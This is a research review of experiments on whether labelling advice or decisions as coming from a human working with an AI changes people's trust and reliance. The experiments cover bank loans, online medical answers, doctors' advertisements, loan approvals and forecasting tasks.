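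A customer on the central route might follow the banker because she expects a banker with an AI to predict defaults better than an AI alone. On the peripheral route, she might do so because she feels more comfortable when a person is involved. Telling customers how accurate the advice is should help those on the central route decide how far to rely on it, but a banker's name may make those on the peripheral route follow poor advice as readily as good advice.

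The researchers favour the peripheral route for two reasons, both from the field experiment. Customers followed the banker and AI together no more than the banker alone, but they should have followed the combination more if they had valued it. The label also had a larger effect on riskier loans, where customers presumably felt less certain and so relied more on cues.

Neither reason is very strong. The comparison with the "human" label counts against the idea that customers think two advisers are better than one, but they could still have believed that any banker judges loans better than an AI does, which would also be a belief about quality. The argument from risk rests on a small number of loans, and it has another problem. Petty and Cacioppo expect people to put more effort into judging a message when it is more important to be right. A risky loan makes the decision harder, which favours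 relying on cues, but it may also make customers more careful, which favours weighing the arguments.

The theory allows the same feature to work as a cue for one person and as an argument for another. Critics mentioned in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* say this flexibility makes the theory hard to prove wrong. Some of them also doubt that the two routes are separate processes, although a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the model's main prediction.

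Customers in the bank also read reasons to trust the banker. The AI and hybrid groups read a description of the AI and learned that it had identified 70% of defaulters in a test. The hybrid group also read that the banker could combine her expertise with the AI's information to recommend more accurately, and that her commission gave her no incentive to mislead them. The "human" group read the same assurance about commission, but the AI group read nothing similar.

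That promise may have mattered a lot. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, reports that Kormylo and colleagues ran a financial market experiment in which people rejected advice from human experts who might betray them, and earned 20% less as a result. They did not reject an algorithm's advice when the financial risk was the same. Customers who suspect that their banker is paid to sell them something may therefore trust her no more than an AI, but the bank had told these customers not to worry about that.

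Uniqueness neglect is the worry that an algorithm overlooks a patient's particular circumstances. It is a less likely explanation in investing than in medicine, because the chance that a truck driver defaults on a loan doesn't depend on who lends the money.

Evidence from a larger service suggests that human advisers affect both feelings and beliefs. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied a service from the investment company Vanguard in which an algorithm manages each client's portfolio and a human adviser explains it and helps with matters such as tax. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers by workload, so the matching was close to random. Clients whose adviser had a good record of keeping clients were about 23% less likely to quit in calm markets, and these advisers also made a difference in turbulent ones.

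The advisers could not change the algorithm's returns, but Greig and colleagues estimate that the advisers helped by reducing clients' discomfort with the algorithm and uncertainty about its performance. Reducing discomfort fits the peripheral route, but uncertainty about performance concerns the quality of the service. Every client had a human adviser, so the study compares better advisers with worse ones and can't show what a purely automated service would have achieved.

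### The online follow-up

In the summer of 2024, Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment to remove the differences between the descriptions and measure customers' reasons directly. They recruited 100 German speakers through the research recruitment website Prolific and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone saw the same ten loans and the bankers' version of the advice. For 44 people the label named an AI, and for 43 it named a bank adviser with access to an AI. The two descriptions were about equally long, gave the same accuracy of about 70%, and did not mention commission.

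Participants' final choices agreed with the advice 71% of the time under the hybrid label and 65% of the time under the AI label. The adjusted difference was 7.1 points, statistically significant but less than half the 15.5 points found in the bank. The descriptions of the advisers may explain some of the larger effect there, although the two estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The follow-up is better evidence that the label alone matters, because the advice and the stated accuracy were identical under both labels.

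Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed how often each type of adviser would be right. On average they guessed 76% for a banker with an AI, 69% for an AI and 65% for a banker. They expected the hybrid to be the most accurate, which seems to support the central route, but adjusting for these guesses hardly changed the effect of the label. The low figure for bankers is also good evidence for the researchers' view. If the bank's customers had similar expectations, they must have followed the "human" advice for some reason other than thinking bankers were more accurate than AI.

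Participants may not have believed the 70% figure. Someone who expected the hybrid to be right 76% of the time may still have thought it better than the AI after reading that both were right 70% of the time. The researchers asked participants how disappointed they were with the figure, but did not ask them to estimate accuracy again.

### How much does emotional trust explain?

The researchers' preferred explanation is emotional trust, which means feeling comfortable relying on an adviser. They contrast it with cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is competent. After participants made their final choices, the researchers measured both kinds of trust, along with disappointment in the adviser's accuracy, willingness to give up autonomy, and whether the adviser shared responsibility for the decision.

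On average, the hybrid label did not significantly raise either emotional trust (an estimated increase of 0.31 points) or cognitive trust (0.34 points). But the less confident participants had been in their first choices, the more the label raised their emotional trust. The researchers found no significant pattern of this kind for the other four measures. Because they tested five measures, this single result (p of about 0.01) is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one.

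They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the label changed agreement with the advice by changing emotional trust. Among participants with high uncertainty, the label raised agreement by an estimated 4.0 points through emotional trust (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). Among those with low uncertainty, the estimate was −1.5 points, which was not significant (−4.2 to 1.2). The difference between the two estimates was significant, at 5.6 points (0.6 to 10.5).

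These results support a role for emotional trust among people who are unsure of themselves, but they do not show that it is the main reason people follow a banker. When the researchers added emotional trust to their regression, the effect of the hybrid label fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so about five-sixths of it remained. The regression therefore does not support Cathy Yang's statement in the HEC Paris press release that the banker's persuasive power is "primarily driven by emotional trust".

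The measurements were also weak. Answers to the three questions about cognitive trust were not very consistent with each other (their reliability was 0.41, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the researchers dropped one of the questions. If the questionnaire misses some cognitive trust, emotional trust will seem more important by comparison. The researchers also dropped a question about whether participants felt secure relying on the adviser, which is central to emotional trust, because its German translation was ambiguous. Finally, they did not assign trust at random, so people who had just followed the advice may have reported feeling comfortable with it because they had followed it.

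In an earlier version of the project, Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the cause. They described an online experiment with 300 people in which the advice always came from the AI and only the label changed. They attributed the effect to "perceived social influence", meaning that people felt some pressure to go along with a human banker. The researchers class both pressure and comfort as peripheral cues, so under either explanation customers were not simply judging accuracy. But a customer who feels comforted is probably better off than one who feels pressured, and a bank that wants to treat its customers well would need to know which feeling it is causing.

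### When does more agreement help the customer?

Getting customers to agree with advice more often helps them only if the advice is good enough. Suppose a customer wants to invest in a loan and the adviser recommends against it. Because the choice is yes or no, one of them must be right. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right when the two disagree. If the customer switches, she replaces a wrong choice with a right one with probability *p*, and a right choice with a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain from each switch is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

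If a label leads to extra switching, then:

change in the share of correct choices = extra share switching × (2*p* − 1)

The bank's estimate of 15.5 points gives these results if all the extra agreement comes from switching:

| Assumed *p* | Change in correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | +6.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −3.1 points |

The values of *p* are assumptions, since Yang and colleagues do not report how often the advice was right when it contradicted a customer. That rate can differ from the adviser's overall accuracy. If the adviser is right about 70% of loans, customers are right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the adviser is right on 28% of loans (0.7 × 0.4) and only the customer on 18% (0.3 × 0.6). They disagree on 46% of loans, so *p* is 28/46, or about 0.61. The 15.5 points of extra agreement would then add only 3.4 points of correct choices. If customers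 were right as often as the adviser, *p* would be 0.5 and they would gain nothing by switching.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, but one missed loan would have paid €131 in profit and another only €17. It also leaves out customers who agreed with the advice from the start but would have changed their minds without the banker's name. The calculation for them should use how often the advice is right when it matches their first choice.

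In the bank, the advice was right on all four loans for which it was identical, so extra agreement improved every choice it changed on those loans. In the online experiment, the hybrid label raised agreement by 8.9 points on the six loans the bankers had rated above 4 for risk, but the bankers were right about only three of them. If the extra agreement was spread evenly over those six loans, it led to as many additional mistakes as additional correct choices. The bankers were right about all four of the safer loans, but there the label raised agreement by a nonsignificant 3.7 points.

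## Online medical advice and loan applications: studies in which human review did not help

Yang and colleagues found that bank customers followed advice more readily from a banker who had used an algorithm than from an algorithm alone. In several other studies, however, people responded to an algorithm with a human reviewer or supervisor much as they did to the algorithm alone.

### A doctor who revises a chatbot's answers

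In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short exchanges from an online health platform. In each one, a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, acid reflux or agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave), and received a written answer. All participants read the same answers, but a third believed a doctor had written them, a third believed an AI had, and a third saw the label "human + AI".

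The 1,050 people in study 1, who were of about 60 nationalities, rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. They rated the answers as more reliable under the "human" label than under either the "AI" label (*d* = 0.28) or the "human + AI" label (*d* = 0.29). The results for empathy were similar (*d* = 0.27 and 0.26). The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand.

Adding a doctor to the AI therefore made no detectable difference to the ratings. With 350 people per label, the study was probably large enough to detect a sizeable effect. Judging by the reported figures, the doctor's involvement is unlikely to have raised the ratings by more than about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly half the drop in ratings when an AI was named.

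Study 2 repeated the experiment with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The results followed the same pattern. This time the researchers also asked participants how willing they would be to follow the advice, and they were less willing under both labels that mentioned AI than under the "human" label (*d* of at least 0.31).

The hybrid in study 2 was a human-reviewed algorithm. Participants had to remember its source as "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", and the researchers excluded the 9% of people who got their source wrong. The null result is therefore not due to people overlooking the doctor.

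At the end of study 2, participants could press a button to save a link to the platform, which did not exist. Of those who had read about the chatbot and the doctor, 22.9% saved the link, compared with 19.3% of those who had read about the doctor alone and 18.5% of those who had read about the chatbot alone. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the group that had read about the doctor alone, and the 4.4-point difference between the two chatbot groups could also easily be due to chance. Saving a link takes little effort and may show only curiosity, so the result doesn't mean that people would follow a chatbot's medical advice. But it suggests that people who rate an AI's advice lower may still want to try the AI.

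ChatGPT 3.5 had written all the answers, and a physician had then edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy. "Human + AI" was therefore the accurate label, but people preferred the same text under a label that left out the AI. A platform that produced its answers this way would make a better impression by mentioning only its doctors. The experiment can't show whether the physician's work improved the advice, because nobody rated the unedited drafts.

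Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find AI dehumanising or worry about uniqueness neglect. The second suggestion fits the study a little awkwardly, because participants were judging advice to other patients, and Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was somebody else.

### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

The same three researchers ran the experiment in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*. Its participants saw advertisements for family doctors, of the kind that appear on billboards and social media, which differed only in what they mentioned about AI. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5:

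| | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| **Empathy** | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| **Willingness to make an appointment** | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating significantly, though the differences were fairly small (*d* between 0.16 and 0.41). Ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds of AI use.

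The result for administration is the hardest to explain. A doctor who uses AI for paperwork still makes all the medical decisions herself, so patients have no reason to fear that software will overlook what is special about them. Perhaps people inferred something about the doctor herself from the mention of AI, for example that she wants to spend less time with patients. An advertisement also contains few other facts, so a remark about AI may influence people more than it would during an appointment.

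In this study, the comparison doctor's advertisement didn't mention AI, but it didn't promise to avoid AI either. As more doctors use AI, patients may start to assume that a doctor uses it unless told otherwise, which could shrink the difference in responses to the two advertisements.

### The same doctor with and without AI

In the German experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants trusted an eye doctor less when her software suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in the images. The experiments also included a doctor who used no AI, which makes it possible to tell whether highlighting features raised trust or suggesting a diagnosis lowered it.

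In the first experiment, trust in the decisions of the doctor without AI averaged 5.28 out of 7, about the same as when the software highlighted features and significantly higher than when it suggested a diagnosis. In the second experiment, some uses of AI did better than no AI at all:

| | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Uniqueness neglect | Willingness to follow the advice |
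|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| **Software highlighted features, doctor saw them with the images** | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| **Software highlighted features, doctor judged the images first** | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| **Software suggested a diagnosis, doctor saw it with the images** | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| **Software suggested a diagnosis, doctor judged the images first** | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

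Participants trusted the decisions significantly more when the software highlighted features than when the doctor had no AI, and significantly less when the doctor saw the software's diagnosis along with the images. When she judged the images first and then looked at the software's diagnosis, trust did not differ significantly from when she had no AI.

So even when the patients' complaints, the doctor and the questionnaire stay the same, a hybrid can do better than a human, worse, or about as well. Earlier studies each tested only one way of using AI, so it is less surprising that they disagreed about whether patients mind. The hybrid's advantage over the doctor without AI is the least certain of these results because it did not appear in the first experiment.

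Several participants wrote that they wanted the doctor to state her own diagnosis before seeing the software's. The order of work may also affect how people judge a doctor after something goes wrong. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes a mock malpractice case in which a doctor disagreed with an AI that was right. Lay people judged a doctor who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's output, more harshly than one who had first read it without the AI.

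Real patients might not notice such details. Of the 850 people who started the second experiment, 189 were excluded because they could not correctly report what the AI had done or when the doctor had looked at it. Including them did not change the overall pattern, but a clinic that changes its workflow to reassure patients would have to make the change obvious. The participants were also not typical of eye clinic patients, with an average age of 25, and most were women.

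Willingness to follow the advice varied less than trust did, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between the groups. Every scenario ended with a worrying finding that required treatment, and most people would probably act on such a finding even if they had doubts about how the doctor had reached it. The use of software might affect people's willingness more when the advice is to do nothing.

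### Applicants accepted by an algorithm

Companies also use algorithms to decide whether to give someone a loan or a membership. Applicants can't choose whether to follow these decisions, as they could with advice, so researchers can only measure how applicants feel about them.

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies on such decisions. In most of them, participants learned that either an algorithm or a human had accepted or rejected their application, and then rated the company. Accepted customers liked the company more, and were more likely to recommend it, if a human had made the decision. Rejected customers rated the company about the same whoever had decided. Most managers expected the opposite, that customers would mind an algorithm more when it rejected them, according to the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Do Customers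 React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*

Yalcin and colleagues explain this by how people account for success and failure. An applicant who gets a loan from a loan officer can tell herself that the officer saw her merits. She finds it harder to take credit for an algorithm's approval, because the algorithm seems to reduce everyone to numbers. After a rejection, she would rather blame the decision-maker than herself, and she can do so in either case, since a human can be biased and an algorithm can ignore what is special about her.

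In one of the studies, which tested passive oversight, telling customers that an employee monitored the algorithm did little to improve their response. Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, likewise warns companies that involving a human in the process isn't enough if the algorithm still makes the decision.

The explanation predicts this result, because an employee who watches the system for faults has formed no opinion of the applicant, so the applicant can't take the acceptance as a compliment. The same reasoning suggests that applicants would respond better if a loan officer read the file and approved the loan with an algorithm's help, but the study did not test that arrangement.

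In another of the studies, customers did rate the company more highly when the algorithm that accepted them was more humanlike and was named "Sam". When companies did not reveal whether a human or an algorithm had decided, customers reacted as if a human had. A company that cares only about its ratings would therefore gain more from giving its software a human name, or from not disclosing that it made the decision, than from truthfully telling customers that an employee monitors it.

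Mentioning a human supervisor can even be a disadvantage after an algorithm makes a mistake. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) summarises research on companies whose algorithms had made harmful errors. Consumers forgave algorithms more easily than humans, and they reacted less negatively when another technology supervised the algorithm than when a human did. The researchers advised companies not to publicise human supervision after such an error, even though that supervision might help to fix the algorithm.

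Studies of whether people think a decision is fair are less consistent. One experiment in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found that human oversight made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer, though still not as fair as a human's. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), online workers received a decision that an algorithm had based on their work history. Some learned that the decision was final, and others that it was then considered case by case. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues report in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) that the extra step did not significantly change how fair the process seemed.

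Yurrita and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 223 people read about a city that wanted to detect illegal holiday rentals. Some read that a fully automated system made the decisions, and others read that a human and an AI made them together. Participants considered the human and AI together more able and more benevolent than the automated system, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also considered them more honest and principled. Those who thought highly of the decision-maker's ability and integrity were more likely to consider the process fair. Human involvement can therefore improve how people see a decision about someone, so Yalcin's result should not be generalized to all such decisions.

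### Is the hybrid competing with an algorithm or a human?

These studies conflict with the more encouraging ones partly because some studies compare the hybrid with an algorithm and others compare it with a human.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 American patients to choose between descriptions of an AI smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Some descriptions stated that the patient's health care provider had verified the results. This was one of four kinds of information that clearly helped, along with approval by a regulator, high accuracy and an advantage over usual care. Each made patients 14.1 to 19.3% more likely to trust the app and 13.3 to 17.9% more likely to accept it. All four also raised trust and the intention to use the app when patients judged one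 description at a time.

The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | What the human did | Compared with the algorithm alone | Compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soellner and Koenigstorfer | Doctor used AI | Much better | About the same |
| Yang and colleagues | Banker decided after seeing the AI's output | Better | No clear difference |
| Zhu and colleagues | Provider verified the AI's results | Better | Not tested |
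| Reis and colleagues | Doctor revised the AI's answers | No better | Worse |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Employee monitored the algorithm | Little better | Worse |
| *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* | Doctor used AI | Not tested | Worse |
| *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* | Doctor decided, with different kinds of help from AI | Not tested | Better, worse or about the same |

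The study of advertisements, for example, does not contradict the bank's result about the algorithm, because it tested only the comparison with a human.

But the choice of comparison can't explain every difference between the studies' results. Soellner and Koenigstorfer got different results from Reis and colleagues, even though both teams made both comparisons and asked people whether they would follow the advice.

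Seeing the alternatives side by side can also matter. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Nagtegaal in which a human evaluated an algorithm's output before making a decision. For complex decisions, people preferred this arrangement to a human alone only if they had judged both. The study tests the format directly, but it doesn't explain the contrast between the bank and the online medical advice, because each participant in those two experiments saw only one label.

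### Do people act differently from how they rate?

The bank's customers made choices with real money at stake, while the participants in the online medical study rated advice to other people. Perhaps a human's name matters more when people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice to an AI's when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it as bystanders.

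That meta-analysis compared humans with AI and did not cover hybrids. It also fits the online medical study badly, because people there rated the doctor's advice higher even though they were bystanders. The doctor's advice no longer had an advantage when they could act by saving the link. Similarly, the AI affected the German participants' trust more than their willingness to follow the eye doctor's advice. In these two studies, the source of the advice mattered less as people came closer to acting.

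Crediting a human does not always help with financial advice either. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), participants read the same investment report, described as coming from a human, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI whose workings were visible, or an AI under human supervision. They found the report least credible when it was attributed to the supervised AI, but the labels had only small effects on credibility and no effect on how people invested.

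None of these studies randomly assigned participants either to rate a hybrid or to make paid choices about it, so whether the type of measure affects the results remains untested. The next best evidence comes from several studies that used more than one measure with the same participants, and it gives little reason to think that paid choices explain the bank's positive result.

### Does the human decide or only revise?

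The human's role separates the positive and negative results better. The human made the decision in the bank and in study 9 of *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. The doctor in the online study revised what a chatbot had written, and the employee in the loan study only watched. Yurrita and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in earlier research on fairness. Two studies in which a human supervised the algorithm found no significant benefit. Nagtegaal studied a human who treated the algorithm's output as advice, and found a significant benefit under some conditions.

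Patients sometimes ask for this arrangement explicitly. One focus group participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* did not want the AI "to be the final say for my diagnosis" and thought the doctor should make the final decision.

Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Aoki (2021) in which people trusted a human-AI combination significantly more if they were assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision. The comparison of human-led and AI-led labels by Nahar and colleagues is consistent with this. These experiments changed the human's role and kept the rest the same, so they are better evidence of its effect than a comparison between a bank and a health website.

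However, patients can value a human's involvement even when the human doesn't make the decision. In the smartwatch study, they valued having a provider who only verified what the AI had found. The German experiments showed that a doctor who does make the decision can still lose patients' trust.

A better account may be that people consider whether the human has really examined the matter. The second experiment in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* supports this. It compared five beliefs through which a label might affect credibility, and the belief that somebody competent had reviewed the work mattered most. The supervised AI's low rating in the first experiment suggests that the word "supervised" is not enough to make people believe this.

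This would explain why patients trust an eye doctor more if she settles on a diagnosis before looking at the software's, why they like to hear that their provider has verified a result, and why having an employee monitor a loan algorithm did not help. The doctor who revised the chatbot's answers is harder to explain, since she had to read an answer to revise it. Participants may have suspected that she changed little. In study 2, they were told only that a doctor reviewed every response and that it "may be supplemented or revised if necessary", which could also describe a doctor who approves nearly everything.

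Researchers have not tested this account in all these settings. The experiment on investment reports also measured people's beliefs about the review but did not manipulate them, so people who already found the report credible may have concluded that somebody had checked it properly.

### A familiar expert or an anonymous one

Customers can picture a banker at their own bank more easily than an unnamed doctor behind a website, so the banker may have more of the social presence that Soellner and Koenigstorfer consider important. The success of the algorithm called "Sam" suggests that even a name can create some social presence. The smartwatch study is also consistent with this explanation, because the patient's own provider verified the results.

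Physical presence can't be essential, though. The bank's customers never met the people whose advice they read. The label still had an effect, but a smaller one, in the online follow-up, where participants had no connection to the bank. The imaginary eye doctors were new to their patients, and some of their uses of AI were still well received. A doctor in an advertisement is also a particular person, but she lost approval by mentioning AI.

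This difference has the least direct evidence of those considered here. Hou and Jung showed that people rely more on experts than on a randomly picked person, but the humans in their study worked without an algorithm. None of the studies of hybrids compared a familiar expert with an anonymous one who did the same work. Researchers could separate the effects of the doctor's identity and role by telling patients that either their own doctor or an unnamed one had either made the diagnosis or checked the software's.

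## Forecasts and estimates: higher expectations without greater use

In a review of research on human and algorithmic prediction, Mellers, Lu and McCoy suggested that forecasts combining the two may meet less resistance than an algorithm's alone, especially if the algorithm has humanlike features. Numerical estimates and forecasts are well suited to testing this idea because researchers can measure how far people move their answers toward the advice instead of asking how they feel about it. In several experiments, people thought more highly of the human-algorithm combination but used its advice no more than advice from other sources.

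In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from an algorithm, a human expert and a "human-in-the-loop" system, which combines human judgment with an algorithm's output. They used a judge-advisor system, in which people answer a question, see advice and answer again. They also varied whether participants received explicit information about accuracy.

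Participants expected the human-in-the-loop system to be more accurate than the algorithm or the expert, but they did not use its advice more. Explicitly telling participants how accurate the sources were raised their use of advice from all three. The more accurate a source was, the more participants used its advice, whether it came from a human, an algorithm or both.

Cillo and colleagues also found that, within each type of source, people who thought the source more accurate used its advice more. This seems to conflict with the result for the hybrid, which people thought was the most accurate but did not use the most. But the correlation may partly reflect differences between people. Someone who is generally open to advice may both rate an adviser highly and follow it, even if the rating doesn't influence what she does. The experiment with accuracy information is better evidence that beliefs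 about accuracy affect use, because the researchers controlled who received the information.

Participants in the bank's online follow-up also expected the hybrid to be the most accurate. The hybrid label raised their agreement with the advice, but those expectations explained almost none of the increase. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a hybrid label changes what people do, but people's higher expectations of accuracy did not lead them to follow the hybrid much more in either one.

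Cillo and colleagues advise organisations to show that their hybrid is more accurate where they use it, rather than assume that decision makers prefer hybrids. Their results also suggest that a company with a good algorithm could more simply publish the algorithm's track record. Unlike a human's name, an honest record also gives people a reason to ignore poor advice.

### People choose the hybrid but do not follow it more

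Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events, offered them advice and let them revise their forecasts. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second of the two studies, they preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice to either alone for both topics.

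None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. When people decided whether to revise a forecast, they responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

Perhaps the preferences had no effect because participants had not asked for the advice. People might listen more carefully to advice they seek out. In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, a publicly preregistered study plan, Himmelstein (2022) described an experiment in which people had chosen their source. They chose hybrid advice more often than purely human or algorithmic advice, even when looking at it reduced the bonus they could earn. He predicted that people would revise their forecasts more often if hybrid advice was available, and that their forecasts would be more accurate as a result.

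*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments on geopolitical forecasts. Participants had to request advice from their preferred adviser before deciding whether to revise their forecasts. They tended to choose the hybrid when it was available, but their forecasts were no more accurate than when it was unavailable. They also revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever adviser they chose.

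Because participants chose their own advisers, those who received hybrid advice may have differed from the others. For example, cautious people might prefer a hybrid and also revise less, which could hide a real effect of the label. The comparison of conditions with and without a hybrid option is less prone to this problem, and it also showed no benefit.

When people were charged for advice, they requested it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it, perhaps because they saved their requests for questions they were unsure about.

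In experiments where people predict an outcome from several clues, they have preferred algorithmic forecasts before learning any outcomes and human forecasts afterwards. Experiments with time series, such as a product's monthly sales, have found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that the results could conflict because the first group of experiments asked which forecasts people preferred, while the second measured how they used advice.

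One reason for the difference may be that people judge an adviser separately from the advice, a distinction Aydin and Malle draw in *Dissociated Responses to AI*. In their two surveys, advice from an AI persuaded people as strongly as advice from a human, although people viewed the two advisers differently. Someone choosing between advisers can judge only the source, but once she sees a forecast, she can also compare it with her own.

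### How an expectation can fail to change an estimate

Himmelstein reports that participants in his earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, whether the advice was human, algorithmic or hybrid. Following the advice would have made them more accurate on average, because in every condition it pooled the judgments of many people.

University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and others worse, and they varied in how confident they were and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants responded too little to these differences and gave their own judgment too much weight. If people respond so little to real differences in quality, a difference they only infer from a label may have even less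 effect.

The average weight on advice can hide how people use it. On a poster, Himmelstein (2022) divides advice-taking into two steps. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all, which takes little effort. If she does, she then averages it with her own estimate, which takes more. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half moved 60% of the way.

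Himmelstein reanalysed the data from Logg, Minson and Moore and found that the algorithm appreciation they reported came from people's decisions about whether to use the advice at all. People were more likely to use advice from an algorithm, but its source did not drive how they averaged it with their own estimates. If hybrid labels work in the same way, they can help only by persuading people to use advice they would otherwise have ignored.

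The same method, applied to Himmelstein and Budescu's data, revealed some algorithm appreciation that the original analysis had not detected. It appeared in forecasts about the more distant future. The source of a forecast may therefore matter slightly more than their first results suggested, though here the effect favored the algorithm.

Another possibility is that people do act on their expectations, but the differences they expect are too small to have much effect. Suppose that a person's errors are unrelated to her adviser's, and that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate way to combine their estimates is to use this weight:

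best weight on advice = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If a person and an algorithm are both typically off by 10, the best weight for her to put on its advice is 100/200, or 0.5. If she expects a human-algorithm hybrid to be off by only 9, the best weight is 100/181, or about 0.55. So even a rational person who expects the hybrid's errors to be a tenth smaller should give its advice only about 5 percentage points more weight.

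An experiment could easily miss a change of this size. If people's average weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, a comparison between two groups of 100 people has a margin of error of about 8 points. Explicit information about accuracy may have more effect because it can reveal larger differences, or because people trust a figure more than their own guess about what a hybrid can do.

### An expert who chooses the algorithm's inputs

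A human can also contribute before an algorithm makes any predictions, by choosing which facts, called features, it uses. An expert who selects features influences every prediction without making or checking any. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) tested whether people prefer this kind of human involvement and whether it makes them rely more on the algorithm.

The researchers recruited 265 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 216, who earned £5 plus 20 pence for every correct answer. Each person judged 20 medical cases and 20 football matches. They used facts such as age, weight and blood pressure to decide whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and statistics such as shots and passes to decide whether the home team had won. Participants saw twelve facts about each patient or match, and the researchers highlighted the six that the AI used. If the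 AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant saw its prediction and could switch.

For each subject, 109 participants chose whether an algorithm, an expert or both should select the AI's six facts. The other 107 had no choice and read that an algorithm, an expert or both had selected them. The AI actually used the same six facts in every group, so its predictions were identical and only the description differed.

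Across both subjects, participants chose the combination 47.7% of the time, the expert 32.1% and the algorithm 20.2%. But the description did not significantly affect how often participants switched to the AI's answer.

Letting participants choose who selected the facts did not significantly increase switching either. Kornowicz and Thommes compare this with an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova, in which people became less averse to an algorithm if they could choose how it was trained, but not if they could change its inputs. Control over the inputs seems to have less effect than control over the final forecast, which Dietvorst and his co-authors gave people.

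Converted to approximate percentage points, the regression's estimates show that participants switched about 4 points more often when both an expert and an algorithm had selected the facts than when an algorithm had done so alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points less to 10 points more. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with one as big as the 7 points in the bank's online follow-up, so it does not show that people rely equally on all three methods.

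Kornowicz and Thommes also think their descriptions may have been too subtle. Participants could see which six facts the AI used and judge whether the selection was sensible, so they may have learned little from being told that an expert had helped. An expert who examines the individual case, as the bankers did, might make a stronger impression.

The results differed between the two subjects, and participants relied on the AI more where it was less useful:

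| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the combination** | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| **Chose the expert** | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| **Chose the algorithm** | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| **Participants' first answers that were right** | 63.4% | 46.4% |
| **AI right when it disagreed with the participant** | 53.0% | 69.4% |
| **Participants switched to the AI's answer** | 53.9% | 37.8% |

The AI's accuracy when it disagrees with the participant is the *p* in the earlier calculation of when switching helps. For heart disease, *p* was 0.53, so the expected gain from a switch was only 6 percentage points (2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06). For football it was 0.69, and the expected gain was 39 points.

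On the football matches where participants and the AI disagreed, participants raised their accuracy from 31% to 46% by sometimes switching to the AI's prediction. They would have reached 69% by always switching, but they could not know this because they received no feedback between cases and no information about the AI's accuracy. Telling them how accurate the AI was might have helped them more than telling them who had chosen its inputs.

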